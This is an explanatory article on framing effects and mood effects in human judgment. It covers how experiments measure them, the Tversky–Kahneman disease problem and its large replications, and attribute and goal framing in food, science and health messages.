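# Framing effects and mood effects on human judgment: what the experiments show

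## What are framing effects and mood effects, and how are they measured?

Framing effects and mood effects are two ways people's judgments change while the facts they are judging stay the same. Psychologists have run experiments on both since the 1970s, and economists, political scientists and philosophers have argued over the results.

To illustrate framing, Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, asks whether a shopper would pay the same price for ground beef labelled "80% lean" as for the same beef labelled "20% fat". People tend to rate the "lean" version higher. For mood, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, imagine someone walking through a park on a warm day with a favourite ice cream. A charity worker shows the walker a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation, and asks for a donation. The walker's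 feelings come partly from the photograph and partly from the sunshine and ice cream, which have no bearing on Rokia's need but may still affect the donation.

A framing effect is a difference in judgment or choice caused by describing the same options differently. A mood effect is a difference caused by a feeling whose source is unrelated to the matter being judged. Usually, people judge things more favourably in a good mood and less favourably in a bad one, which is called mood-congruent judgment. Experimenters measure both effects by changing something that should be irrelevant, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether people's answers change.

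### When are two descriptions the same?

The beef labels test a principle of rational choice theory. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, published by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in 1986, states it this way: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They called this invariance, and many later writers call it description invariance. In their version, if a person would agree on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, both should lead that person to the same choice, even without that reflection. The shopper therefore decides whether the labels are equivalent. If she grants that 80% lean and 20% fat mean the same thing, the price she is willing to pay should not depend on which label she read.

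Tversky and Kahneman compared invariance, the rule that a preference should not depend on how the options are described, with three other principles behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. They ranked the four by how hard each is to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned cancellation, the rule that a choice should depend only on the circumstances in which the options lead to different results. Some had abandoned transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Every revision of the theory had kept invariance. Most theories do not list it as an assumption because their inputs are probabilities and outcomes, not the words used to present them. These theories therefore have trouble explaining preferences that change with the wording, although scholars still dispute whether reason requires invariance.

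Not all framing experiments test invariance. The political scientist Druckman (2001) distinguishes two kinds in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, as when a speaker presents a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A change of answer counts against invariance only when the facts stay fixed, as they do in equivalence framing. A citizen who would allow the rally after hearing about free speech but ban it after hearing about public safety has not violated invariance, because she was given a different relevant reason each time.

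Equivalence framing and emphasis framing are not always easy to tell apart. Druckman discusses a survey in which 36% of Americans would let Communist newspaper reporters into the United States, but 73% would if they had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Druckman puts this closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question introduces a new consideration, even-handedness. It resembles equivalence framing in that the wording of the target question stayed the same.

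*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) explains that framing effects can be hard to interpret because two logically equivalent statements can still give a listener different information. A politician who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, may be hinting at her own view. The paper also cites a review of political framing experiments in which only about one frame in ten was an equivalence frame. Most of the political literature on framing therefore provides little evidence for or against invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgment.

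Kühberger follows a typology that sorts equivalence framing into three forms. Attribute framing describes one feature in positive or negative terms, as the beef labels do. Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of gains or of losses. In the famous disease problem from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), the sure option is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 die. Goal framing urges an action by describing either the benefits of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it.

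### Feelings that belong to the matter and feelings that do not

Västfjäll and colleagues use "affect" for the good or bad quality of any feeling, and they divide it by source. Integral affect comes from the thing a person is judging, like the pity that Rokia's photograph evokes. Incidental affect comes from something else. Whether a mood is incidental therefore depends on the question. The stroller's pleasure in the sunshine is irrelevant to the donation, but it is good evidence about whether the park is a nice place to sit.

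Moods also differ from emotions in that a mood is mild, lasts a while and need not be about anything, whereas an emotion is more intense and has an object, such as the person one is angry at. This matters for the experiments because people usually know what caused an emotion. Somebody furious about a parking fine can tell herself that the fine has nothing to do with the restaurant she is reviewing. A vague low mood has no obvious cause, so it is easier to mistake for a reaction to the food. Västfjäll and colleagues therefore expect incidental moods to affect unrelated judgments more than incidental emotions do, though they add that an emotion can fade into a mood once the person stops thinking about its cause.

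### Two groups, or the same people twice

Most framing experiments use a between-subjects design. Researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version of the problem, then compare the two groups' answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike except for the wording they read and some chance differences.

When the answer is a choice, the simplest measure of the effect is a difference in percentage points. Kühberger gives an invented example with 30 people in each group. Under the gain wording, 10 of them (33%) take the sure option, and under the loss wording, only 3 (10%) do. The difference of 23 percentage points is statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would seldom occur by chance if wording made no difference. Most people still take the gamble under both wordings, however. A researcher who counts any gap between the groups will report a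 framing effect, but one who requires a majority for the sure gain and a majority for the risky loss will report only a partial effect, because only the second condition is met.

In the same example, nobody saw both versions, so comparing the groups can't show which individuals the wording moved. If every shift ran in one direction, 23% of people would choose differently under the other wording. If some people shift the opposite way and partly cancel out the rest, the figure could be as high as 43%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, raise this problem for research on moral judgment, arguing that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate how widespread framing effects are.

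Researchers can instead use a within-subjects design, in which the same people answer both versions. This design shows whose answers changed, and it needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But someone who recognises the second problem as the first one reworded may repeat the earlier answer to look consistent. Researchers commonly try to mask the link with filler questions or a delay. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago examined this practice in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*.

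### What a d of 0.60 looks like

Percentage points work for choices between two options. They do not work for ratings, and a 12-point gap on one scale may mean something quite different from a 12-point gap on another. Researchers therefore often report an effect size called d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose two groups rate a burger from 0 to 100, the "lean" group averages 62, the "fat" group averages 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 20. Then d = 12/20 = 0.60. The groups still overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the "lean" group gives a higher rating than only about 73% of the "fat" group.

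Kühberger puts the effect in the disease problem at about d = 0.60 and translates it into choices in two steps. The first turns d into a correlation, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1:

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.60 / √4.36 ≈ 0.29

The second translation splits the correlation evenly around 50%, which gives 50 + 14 = 64% in one group and 50 − 14 = 36% in the other. If 100 people read each version, roughly 64 would pick the sure option under one wording and 36 under the other. This translation is a convention that slightly overstates the effect (two bell curves 0.60 standard deviations apart, cut at their midpoint, give 62% against 38%), but it conveys the scale. An effect of this size changes which option the majority picks, though a large minority still picks the other option under each wording.

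### How to put someone in a mood, and how to check

Moods are harder to change than descriptions, which researchers can simply reword. To measure the effect of a mood, researchers have to induce it in randomly assigned participants. Comparing people who arrive cheerful with people who arrive gloomy is not enough, because the two groups may also differ in health, money or temperament.

*How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar et al., 2019) lists the usual methods for inducing a mood. Participants watch a happy or sad film clip, recall a personal event, listen to music, look at pictures, read emotional statements, or go through a staged success or failure. Outside the laboratory, experimenters have handed out small gifts or left a coin for someone to find. A comparison group typically gets something bland, such as a nature documentary.

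Mood induction methods change how people say they feel. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. *Relative effectiveness and validity of mood induction procedures* (Westermann, Spies and colleagues, 1996) compared eleven methods and found that films and stories had the strongest effect. These results don't show whether the induced feeling also affects judgments of unrelated things, which mood research has to establish.

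To check whether a mood induction worked, researchers usually ask people to rate their feelings before and after it. In *The influence of an induced negative emotional state on autobiographical memory coherence*, a sad film raised ratings of sadness by d = 1.44 and lowered ratings of happiness by almost exactly as much. The happy film raised happiness ratings by only d = 0.50. The clips also shifted ratings of the other emotions measured, so a difference between the "sad" group and the rest may not be due to sadness alone.

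Self-ratings can be misleading because a participant who is asked "how sad are you?" right after a sad film can guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. Psychologists call the cues that prompt such guesses demand characteristics. Westermann and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that controlled for them, and smaller effects on behaviour than on self-reports, although the effects on behaviour stayed above zero. They concluded that demand explains part, but not all, of the apparent effect of mood inductions. Bodily measures are not an easy alternative, at least for telling one emotion from another. Siegel et al. (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of responses such as heart rate and found no pattern that clearly distinguished between emotions.

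Asking people how they feel can also change what is being measured. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, describe an experiment in which sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives, but only if nobody first asked them how they felt. Naming the feeling apparently led them to connect it with its real cause. In other settings, a manipulation check may strengthen the feeling. Filling in a hostility scale, for example, can turn vague irritation into definite anger. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 psychology papers from 2015 and early 2016 and found that 204 used a manipulation check. In 180 of those, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point, so the researchers could not tell whether asking it had changed the outcome. Testing the induction beforehand on a separate group of people is safer.

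### Why published effects run large

Small studies give erratic results. With 20 people in each group, a few unusual participants can double an effect or wipe it out. Small samples can therefore produce apparent failures as well as apparent successes. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a 2026 replication, raises the possibility that earlier contrary findings came only from chance variation in samples of under 100.

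Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than null ones, keeps erratic results from averaging out as they would if all were published. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.20 and many teams test it with 20 people per group. At that size, a result is statistically significant by the usual standard only if the observed d is at least about 0.64. Roughly one team in ten will get there by luck. If only those teams publish, every paper in the literature will report an effect at least three times too large, even if no one cheated. With 200 people per group, the threshold falls to about 0.20, half the teams reach it, and the published average is near 0.28, which is still too high but much closer to the true effect.

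A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, has the same problem, because averaging exaggerated results gives an exaggerated average. Statisticians have devised corrections that estimate the missing results, and when Siegel et al. applied one to the bodily effects of induced emotion, the estimated effects shrank. But the corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and specialists disagree about which method to trust.

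Preregistration addresses the problem before data collection. Researchers publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis. Without this record, a team can measure five unrelated outcomes and report whichever one is statistically significant. If there is no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%, rather than the nominal 5%. Some journals also review the plan and commit to publishing the study before the results are known.

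A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether its result recurs, and a multi-laboratory replication has many teams run the same procedure at once. Brohmer and von Götz report in *Framing Effect* that 36 laboratories on three continents tested more than 6,000 people in the first Many Labs project. The large sample keeps chance variation small. The organisers also combined the results from every laboratory, whatever they were, so Kühberger treats the project's estimate of the framing effect as free of publication bias. Running the same procedure in many places also shows whether an effect depends on who the participants are.

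None of this fixes a badly designed experiment. Hauser and colleagues point out that a study can replicate every time and still be meaningless. If a sad film also makes viewers hostile to the experimenter, researchers in 36 laboratories may all reproduce the result and attribute it to sadness, even if the hostility caused it.

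## What did Tversky and Kahneman find, and has it held up?

Framing became famous through experiments in which students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia filled in short questionnaires during class. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported ten problems from these questionnaires in 1981, in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. The first two are the two versions of the disease problem, which researchers have since given to more than 100,000 people. The others get less attention. In one of them, most people choose a pair of bets that nobody wants once the two bets are added together.

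### The disease problem

Participants imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and they chose between two programs. One group of 152 was told that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. B also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), so the programs differ only in risk. In this group, 72% chose A.

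A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. C is the same program as A, and D is the same as B, but only 22% chose C, 50 percentage points below the share of the first group that chose A.

A fixed attitude to risk could explain either majority alone but not both, because the two groups differed only by chance and in what they read. Tversky and Kahneman explained the results with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. They also mentioned, without giving figures, that university faculty and physicians showed the same pattern.

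Tversky and Kahneman reported slightly different numbers in an earlier technical report, *The Framing of Decisions and the Rationality of Choice* (1980). There, 76% of participants chose the sure program under the gain wording and 13% under the loss wording, a gap of 63 points. The group sizes differ too, so these figures apparently come from another round of questionnaires. The wording also differed slightly, since only the 1981 version told participants to treat the numbers as exact scientific estimates.

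### Two gambles at once

In the third problem, 150 people made two choices together. The instructions told them to look at both before answering either.

The first choice was between A, a sure gain of $240, and B, a 25% chance to win $1,000. Most people (84%) took the sure gain. The second was between C, a sure loss of $750, and D, a 75% chance to lose $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. 73% of the participants chose both A and D, and only 3% chose both B and C.

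Each pair's possible outcomes come from adding its two parts. Someone who chooses A and D gains $240 for certain and has a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so they have a 75% chance of ending up down $760 and a 25% chance of ending up ahead $240. Someone who chooses B and C loses $750 for certain and has a 25% chance of winning $1,000, so they have a 75% chance of ending up down $750 and a 25% chance of ending up ahead $250.

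| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance | Chose this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 | 73% |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 | 3% |

B and C is $10 better in both columns. Decision theorists say it dominates A and D, meaning it gives a better result at the same odds. Someone who picks A and D can still do better than someone who picks B and C, because the two gambles are separate draws. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two pairs already added up, all of them chose B and C.

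They concluded that people had treated the problem as two separate decisions. Their percentages fit this conclusion. If the first choice didn't affect the second, the share choosing both A and D should be 0.84 × 0.87, or 73%, which is the share they found.

This result is harder to explain away than the one from the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman said that a person who sees both versions of the disease problem may notice that her answers conflict and still not know which one to give up. The gambles don't pose that difficulty, because the combined version shows which pair is better.

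The effect also appeared with real payoffs, though the test was weak. A new group of 126 people faced the same gambles with every amount divided by 50, and knew that one participant in ten would play for money. The inferior pair was again the most popular, with 60% choosing it and 6% choosing the better one. But dividing by 50 reduces the $10 advantage to 20 cents, and a one-in-ten chance of playing reduces it to an average of 2 cents. The experiment shows that people don't do the addition for 2 cents, but it is little evidence of what they would do with large sums at stake.

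### A prize that only sounds certain

Three more problems tested whether people respond to certainty that exists only in the description. A separate group of about 80 people answered each one, and one participant in ten again played for money.

In the first problem, people chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% took the sure $30. In another, both chances were cut to a quarter, so people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. Only 42% chose the $30 option. This drop violates expected utility theory, under which cutting both chances by the same factor should not change the preference. It does not violate description invariance, because the two problems offer different odds.

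The remaining problem was a game in two stages. Players had a 75% chance of going out at the first stage with nothing. Those who survived would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and players had to choose between these before the game began. The overall chance of winning was 0.25 × 1 = 25% for the $30 and 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% for the $45. These are the same odds and prizes as in the one-stage lottery, but 74% chose the $30 in the two-stage game, compared with 42% in the one-stage lottery.

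Tversky and Kahneman called this the pseudocertainty effect. People apparently ignored the first stage, because it was the same whatever they chose, and treated the $30 as guaranteed. The article also describes an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which a hypothetical vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as working half the time than when it was described as working perfectly against one of two equally common strains.

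### A lost ticket and a cheap calculator

The last problems in the article concern what later writers call mental accounting, the way people assign gains and costs to separate budgets. Of 183 people who imagined losing a $10 bill on the way into a theatre, 88% would still buy a $10 ticket. Of 200 who imagined losing a ticket that had cost them $10, only 46% would buy another. Both groups are $10 poorer and face the same price at the door. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people charge the second ticket to the same account as the first, so the play seems to cost $20.

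In the other problem, a shopper is about to buy a jacket and a calculator for $140 and learns that a branch 20 minutes away sells the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68% of respondents said they would make the trip, but only 29% did when the prices were swapped, even though the saving, the drive and the total bill were the same.

*The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* supports the calculator result with evidence from stores. Pratt, Wise and Zeckhauser found that when one product costs twice as much as another on average, its price varies almost twice as much from store to store (a ratio of 1.86 to 1). If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on any purchase, the spread should be about the same for cheap and expensive goods.

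Neither problem strictly tests description invariance. Losing a ticket and losing a banknote are different events, even if they cost the same, and a $15 calculator is a different purchase from a $125 one. The large replications described below used the disease problem or close variants of it, so they are not evidence that the ticket and calculator findings replicate.

### What later studies of the disease problem found

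The original effect was very large. To compare it with later estimates, we can convert the percentages to d. One common method starts with the odds of choosing the sure program, which were 72/28 = 2.57 under the gain wording and 22/78 = 0.28 under the loss wording. The first is about 9.1 times the second, and multiplying the natural logarithm of 9.1 by 0.55 gives a d of about 1.2.

No meta-analysis has found an average effect that large. Kühberger published the first comprehensive one in 1998, covering more than 100 framing studies and about 30,000 participants, and found an average d of 0.31. Many of the tasks differed considerably from the disease problem. In 1999, Kühberger and colleagues pooled only disease-type problems, from more than 40 studies. On average, 63% of participants chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss. That 22-point gap is less than half the original, and the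 same conversion gives a d of about 0.5.

Neither figure allowed for publication bias. In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the 1998 analysis with a correction for it and got an estimate of 0.52. Kühberger infers from the upward correction that framing research has no publication bias. That seems too strong, because the correction should lower an estimate or leave it unchanged, so an increase could also mean that the method suits this literature badly.

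Many Labs gives a better reason to believe the higher figure. It included every result, so its estimate of d = 0.60 needed no correction. The early meta-analyses apparently did not exaggerate the effect, though the 1981 experiment gave an unusually high value.

Chance in the original sample can't fully explain why later studies found smaller gaps on average. With about 150 people per group, the margin of error on a 50-point gap is roughly 10 points either way, and the later averages fall well below that range. Tversky and Kahneman described their problems as "selected illustrations", and researchers who pick their clearest demonstrations tend to pick ones that produced large effects. Stanford and British Columbia students in the late 1970s may also have differed from later participants, who are more likely to have seen the problem before.

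#### Asking during a real epidemic

The largest body of data comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The COVIDiSTRESS survey, a volunteer project of about 150 researchers, recruited people through social media between 30 March and 30 May 2020. Participants imagined the disease in their own country, and the survey left out the original problem's description of it as "Asian".

Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries and found a framing effect of d = 0.69. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, analysed 102,830 answers from 49 countries and found the effect in every country, with an average size of 0.61 on a closely related scale. The two papers count as one test because they use the same survey and differ mainly in which responses they kept.

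The size of the effect varied from country to country, which Many Labs had not found. Rachev and colleagues suggest that they detected the variation because they sampled a wider range of countries; more than 70% of the Many Labs participants were American. Their survey does not show how large the effect is in any national population, because its participants were not a representative sample. They volunteered through a link on social media, and about 73% were women.

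Rachev and colleagues had predicted that the stress of the pandemic would make the effect larger, and their estimate of 0.69 is above the 0.60 from Many Labs. But there are two reasons to doubt that stress caused the difference. First, people who reported more stress showed only a slightly larger framing effect. One standard deviation of extra stress went with an increase of 0.04, on a scale where the framing effect was about 1.24. Second, the increase over Many Labs appeared only among women. Among men, the estimate was 0.68, compared with 0.77 in Many Labs.

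Almost 7,000 participants recognised the disease problem, and the wording affected them less than it affected people who had never seen it, by the equivalent of about 0.15 in d. As the problem becomes better known, replications may therefore find smaller effects even if people are still just as open to framing.

The survey also asked whether people had done everything they could to slow the spread of the virus. Their answers were unrelated to which program they chose, and people who reported doing more were no more or less affected by the wording. A choice between two imaginary programs with exact probabilities seems to reveal little about how someone behaves in an actual epidemic.

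#### Changing everything except the frame

Most studies of this kind kept the original's 600 lives and its probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, so the result could depend on some quirk of those materials even after forty years of replication. Kühberger describes a 2022 study in which DeKay and colleagues addressed this by building a large set of small experiments, each with its own combination of features, and looking at the framing effect across all of them.

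DeKay and colleagues had some participants decide about human lives and others about money, animals or crops. The amounts at stake ranged from a tenth of a baseline figure to ten times it, and the probability took 13 values. The researchers also varied whether the probability appeared as a fraction, a percentage or in words, which option came first, and whether the two options were equally good on average. In some versions, a slightly risky option replaced the sure one. The framing effect appeared in almost all of these variations and averaged about 26 percentage points. If the two groups' percentages were equally far above and below 50%, that is a d of about 0.6, in line with the Many Labs result.

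Steiger and Kühberger found average effects from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the features of the task, so 0.6 describes the classic problem and close variants of it rather than risky-choice framing in general. The newest test, the 2026 replication *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found the effect again with fuller descriptions of the options.

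Some researchers now use the disease problem to check whether their participants give usable answers. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) did this with people from two online recruitment services in *Online panels in social science research*. They chose the problem because its effect is strong enough that, if it failed to appear, they could attribute the failure to the sample.

### A shift is not always a reversal

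Some researchers count any shift between the two groups as a framing effect, while others require a reversal, in which a majority takes the sure gain and a majority also takes the risky loss. Kühberger calls these the unidirectional and bidirectional tests. The 1981 result passes both easily, since 72% took the sure gain and 78% took the risky loss.

The average later result passes the second test only narrowly. In the 1999 meta-analysis, 63% chose the sure gain and 59% the risky loss. If a new study got these percentages with 100 people in each group, the 22-point shift and the majority for the sure gain would both be statistically significant. The 59% majority for the risky loss, which a full reversal also requires, would not be, because 100 people tossing fair coins to choose would split at least that unevenly about 9% of the time.

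Whether a reversal appears also depends on how much a population prefers certainty under either frame. If 80% of people chose the sure gain and 58% chose the sure loss, the wording would shift choices by 22 points, as much as in the meta-analysis, but the majority would choose the sure option both times. In the pandemic survey, Rachev and colleagues found that people in richer countries chose the sure program more often, whichever wording they read.

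The shift is therefore the better measure of what the wording does. A reversal is more striking, and it matters a great deal if the choice goes to a vote, but it occurs only when the share of people choosing a program crosses 50%, which has no special significance. Under standard utility theory, people may like or dislike risk, so they need not split evenly between two programs that save the same number on average, but the description should not change their choices.

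### How many people would switch?

Neither measure shows how many individuals would change their minds. Each participant in the 1981 experiment read only one version, so the data can't support Kühberger's claim that about 75% of them showed the effect and 25% did not.

The percentages do limit how many people could switch answers between the two wordings. Since 72% chose the sure program under the gain wording and 22% chose it under the loss wording, at least 50% of people would have to switch. At most 94% would switch, if all 72% abandoned the sure program under the loss wording and a different 22% moved towards it. The share switching in the expected direction, away from the sure program under the loss wording, is between 50% and 72%. For the average result in the 1999 meta-analysis, the limits are so wide that they are nearly useless, since anywhere from 22% to 96% of people might change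 their answer.

In a note at the end of their 1981 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported every combination of answers from a group of 205 people who were given all three lottery problems, without real money. In the two-stage game, 112 people (55%) preferred the $30 prize, compared with 50 (24%) in the one-stage lottery with identical odds. The totals shifted by 30 points, but 104 people (51%) gave different answers to the two problems. The shift in the totals was smaller because 83 people moved away from the $30 and 21 moved towards it, partly cancelling each other out.

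Forty-nine people, almost a quarter, chose differently in the two-stage game than in the simple choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Because 24 switched in one direction and 25 in the other, the totals barely changed, with 112 people choosing the $30 in one problem and 111 in the other. An experimenter who gave the problems to two separate groups would have concluded that adding the first stage had no effect.

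Some of this switching has nothing to do with framing. People who are nearly indifferent between two options, or not paying attention, may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The 21 people who moved against the trend probably switched for reasons like these, and if so, a similar number of the 83 who moved with it may have as well. To find out how many people switch because of the frame, an experimenter would also have to ask some participants the identical question twice and subtract the changes that occur anyway.

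## Which other changes of wording alter judgment, and by how much?

In the disease problem, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. Most wording in shops, clinics and newspapers involves no such choice. For example, a label may give the fat content of one product, or a leaflet may recommend one habit. The effect of wording in these cases ranges from larger than in the disease problem to too small to measure.

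### Lean beef and fat beef

The standard example of attribute framing comes from Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988). Consumers rated several qualities of ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat", and rated the "lean" beef better. When they tasted the meat, the difference in ratings shrank.

Levin and Gaeth used an averaging model to explain why the label had less effect after tasting. In this model, a person's opinion of a product is a weighted average of everything they know about it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the "lean" label alone would produce a rating of 70 out of 100, the "fat" label alone 50, and the taste alone 60, and that taste counts three times as much as the label. After tasting, the ratings are (70 + 3 × 60)/4 = 62.5 and (50 + 3 × 60)/4 = 57.5, so the gap falls from 20 points to 5. Kühberger cites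 newer research in which experience of a product reduced or eliminated the effect.

If the averaging model is right, experiments that give people only a label measure attribute framing at its strongest. A shopper who has cooked the same mince for years should be less influenced by the label. But experience reduces the effect only when it is informative, and people can't tell from their own experience whether a vaccine works.

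Kühberger considers attribute framing robust, though he knows of no meta-analysis that covers all of it. Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021) did one for food, *The effect of attribute framing on consumers’ attitudes and intentions toward food*, which pooled 25 articles published since 1987. They converted the average answers to a seven-point scale and estimated how much positive wording changed them, allowing for features such as the country and the type of participant. Positive wording raised attitudes towards the food by 0.51 points (standard error 0.09) and changed intentions, such as plans to buy it, by −0.01 points.

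This could mean that framing changes what people think of a food without changing what they plan to do about it. Dolgopolova and colleagues suggest that attitudes are easier to shift because they come before intentions in the chain that leads to action. However, the two sets of results also differ in other ways. Three-quarters of the attitude results concerned a specific product, compared with 28% of the intention results. A quarter of the attitude results involved a product label, and none of the intention results did.

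Many of the 25 articles also define attribute framing loosely. Only five compared lean with fat or fat-free with fat. Several others told one group the advantages of organic, junk or ethnic food and the other group the disadvantages, so the two groups received different facts. The zero effect on intentions may therefore reveal little about strictly equivalent labels. Levin and Gaeth mention a 1985 experiment in which people did say they were more likely to buy ground beef when they read its percentage of lean meat. Dolgopolova and colleagues found no eligible study that had measured what people actually buy.

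### "43% succeeded" and "57% failed"

Attribute framing can also change how people weigh scientific evidence. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* (Barnes, Tobin and colleagues, 2016) reports five experiments. In the last, 662 students were asked to imagine that they had high blood pressure and had to choose between two invented drugs. One study had found the first drug slightly more effective, though with more side effects, and a second had found the other drug, Trocamazor, much more effective.

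A final sentence told the students how often other researchers had managed to replicate the second study. Some read the percentage of attempts that had succeeded, and others read the percentage that had failed. Each student saw only one version. These are the shares that chose Trocamazor:

| Attempts that succeeded | Success wording | Failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 62% | 54% |
| 43% | 80% | 43% |
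| 81% | 90% | 49% |
| 92% | 93% | 42% |

When 43% of the attempts had succeeded, the wording moved choices by 37 percentage points, or a d of about 0.9 using the earlier conversion for the disease problem. The 8-point gap in the top row was not statistically significant.

In the right-hand column, however, students who read that 8% of attempts had failed were no keener on the drug than students who read that 92% had failed. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the failure wording confused people so much that they picked a drug at random, which would produce shares of about the size seen here (42% to 54%). Part of the gap may therefore come from people misreading the sentence, rather than understanding it and still being swayed by the wording.

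The earlier experiments are more convincing because ratings rose with the replication rate under both wordings. In the first, 172 students rated obscure or made-up scientific claims on a six-point scale. Some claims stood alone and others came with a replication rate. Ratings averaged 0.93 points lower under the failure wording, or roughly 0.7 of the standard deviation of a single rating. To make a claim more credible than it was with no information, the replication rate had to exceed about 31% under the success wording and 79% under the failure wording. A 50% replication rate would therefore have made a claim more credible to the group given the success wording and less credible to the group given the failure wording.

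Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 188 American adults aged 25 to 83 and found a smaller gap of 0.62 points (d of about 0.45).

Barnes and colleagues also tried replacing percentages with counts, such as "6 of the 10 studies", because people often reason better with counts. The gap fell to 0.26 points when there had been ten attempts, but was 0.55 points when there had been five, close to the adults' gap with percentages. In the drug experiment, counts did not help at all. When 4 of 10 attempts had succeeded, 82% chose Trocamazor under the success wording and 36% under the failure wording. The researchers suggest that science journalists may be able to reduce framing effects by using counts, but their results only weakly support this.

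### Three infections or 197 escapes

Comparing kinds of framing across separate studies is risky because the participants and scales differ. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2013) partly avoided this problem by randomly dividing 500 male students into ten groups, giving each group one medical problem in one wording, and having all of them answer on six-point scales.

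Students thought better of a medicine when they read that 70 of 100 patients had improved than when they read that 30 had not (d = 0.64). A hospital version of the disease problem produced an effect of d = 0.52.

Wording had a much larger effect in a problem about two eye surgeons. Each had treated 200 patients, some of whom ended up with slightly worse sight or developed keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea. Two groups read the same results in different words. One group read how many patients had kept their sight (191 for Surgeon A and 198 for Surgeon B) and how many had developed keratitis (3 and 10), and leaned towards A. The other group read how many had avoided keratitis (197 and 190) and how many had lost some sight (9 and 2), and leaned towards B.

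The surgeons differ by seven patients on both complications, however the patients are counted. But that difference looks large between 3 and 10 and tiny between 191 and 198, so the complication with the small numbers dominated the choice. Peng and colleagues report a d of 1.21, but their averages and standard deviations imply about 1.5. Either figure is at least twice the effect in the disease problem. Only about 100 students answered this problem, though, so the exact size deserves little weight until someone replicates the result.

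### Promising a benefit or warning of a cost

In goal framing, a campaigner stresses either what people gain by acting or what they lose by not acting. Campaigners are often advised to stress the losses, on the grounds that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

One of the problems that Peng and colleagues set seems to support this. Some students read that giving up bacon would lower their cholesterol and their risk of heart disease, and others read that continuing to eat it would raise both. The second group was readier to stop, with a d of 0.40. (The results section of the paper states the opposite, but the averages and the later discussion both favour the warning.)

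Pooled evidence gives far less reason to prefer either message. Kühberger cites several meta-analyses of health and persuasion messages and describes the effects as very small and mostly insignificant. For skin cancer, *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection* combined 33 comparisons with 4,168 participants. The average correlation between the wording and how persuasive people found the message was −0.020, equivalent to a d of about 0.04. The 95% confidence interval excludes effects larger than a d of about 0.12 in either direction. The comparisons were between the two messages, so they don't show whether either one works better than no message.

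In a more careful version of the advice, the right message depends on the behaviour. Messages about benefits should work better for preventing illness, as with sunscreen, and warnings should work better for detecting it, as with cancer screening, where the test can bring bad news. Two meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen fit this pattern, although Dolgopolova and colleagues describe them as conflicting. The 2007 analysis found an advantage for benefits in messages about prevention, and the 2009 analysis found a slight advantage for warnings in messages about detection. Even so, the differences are too small to base a campaign on, and benefits did not work better for sun protection, although it is a preventive behaviour.

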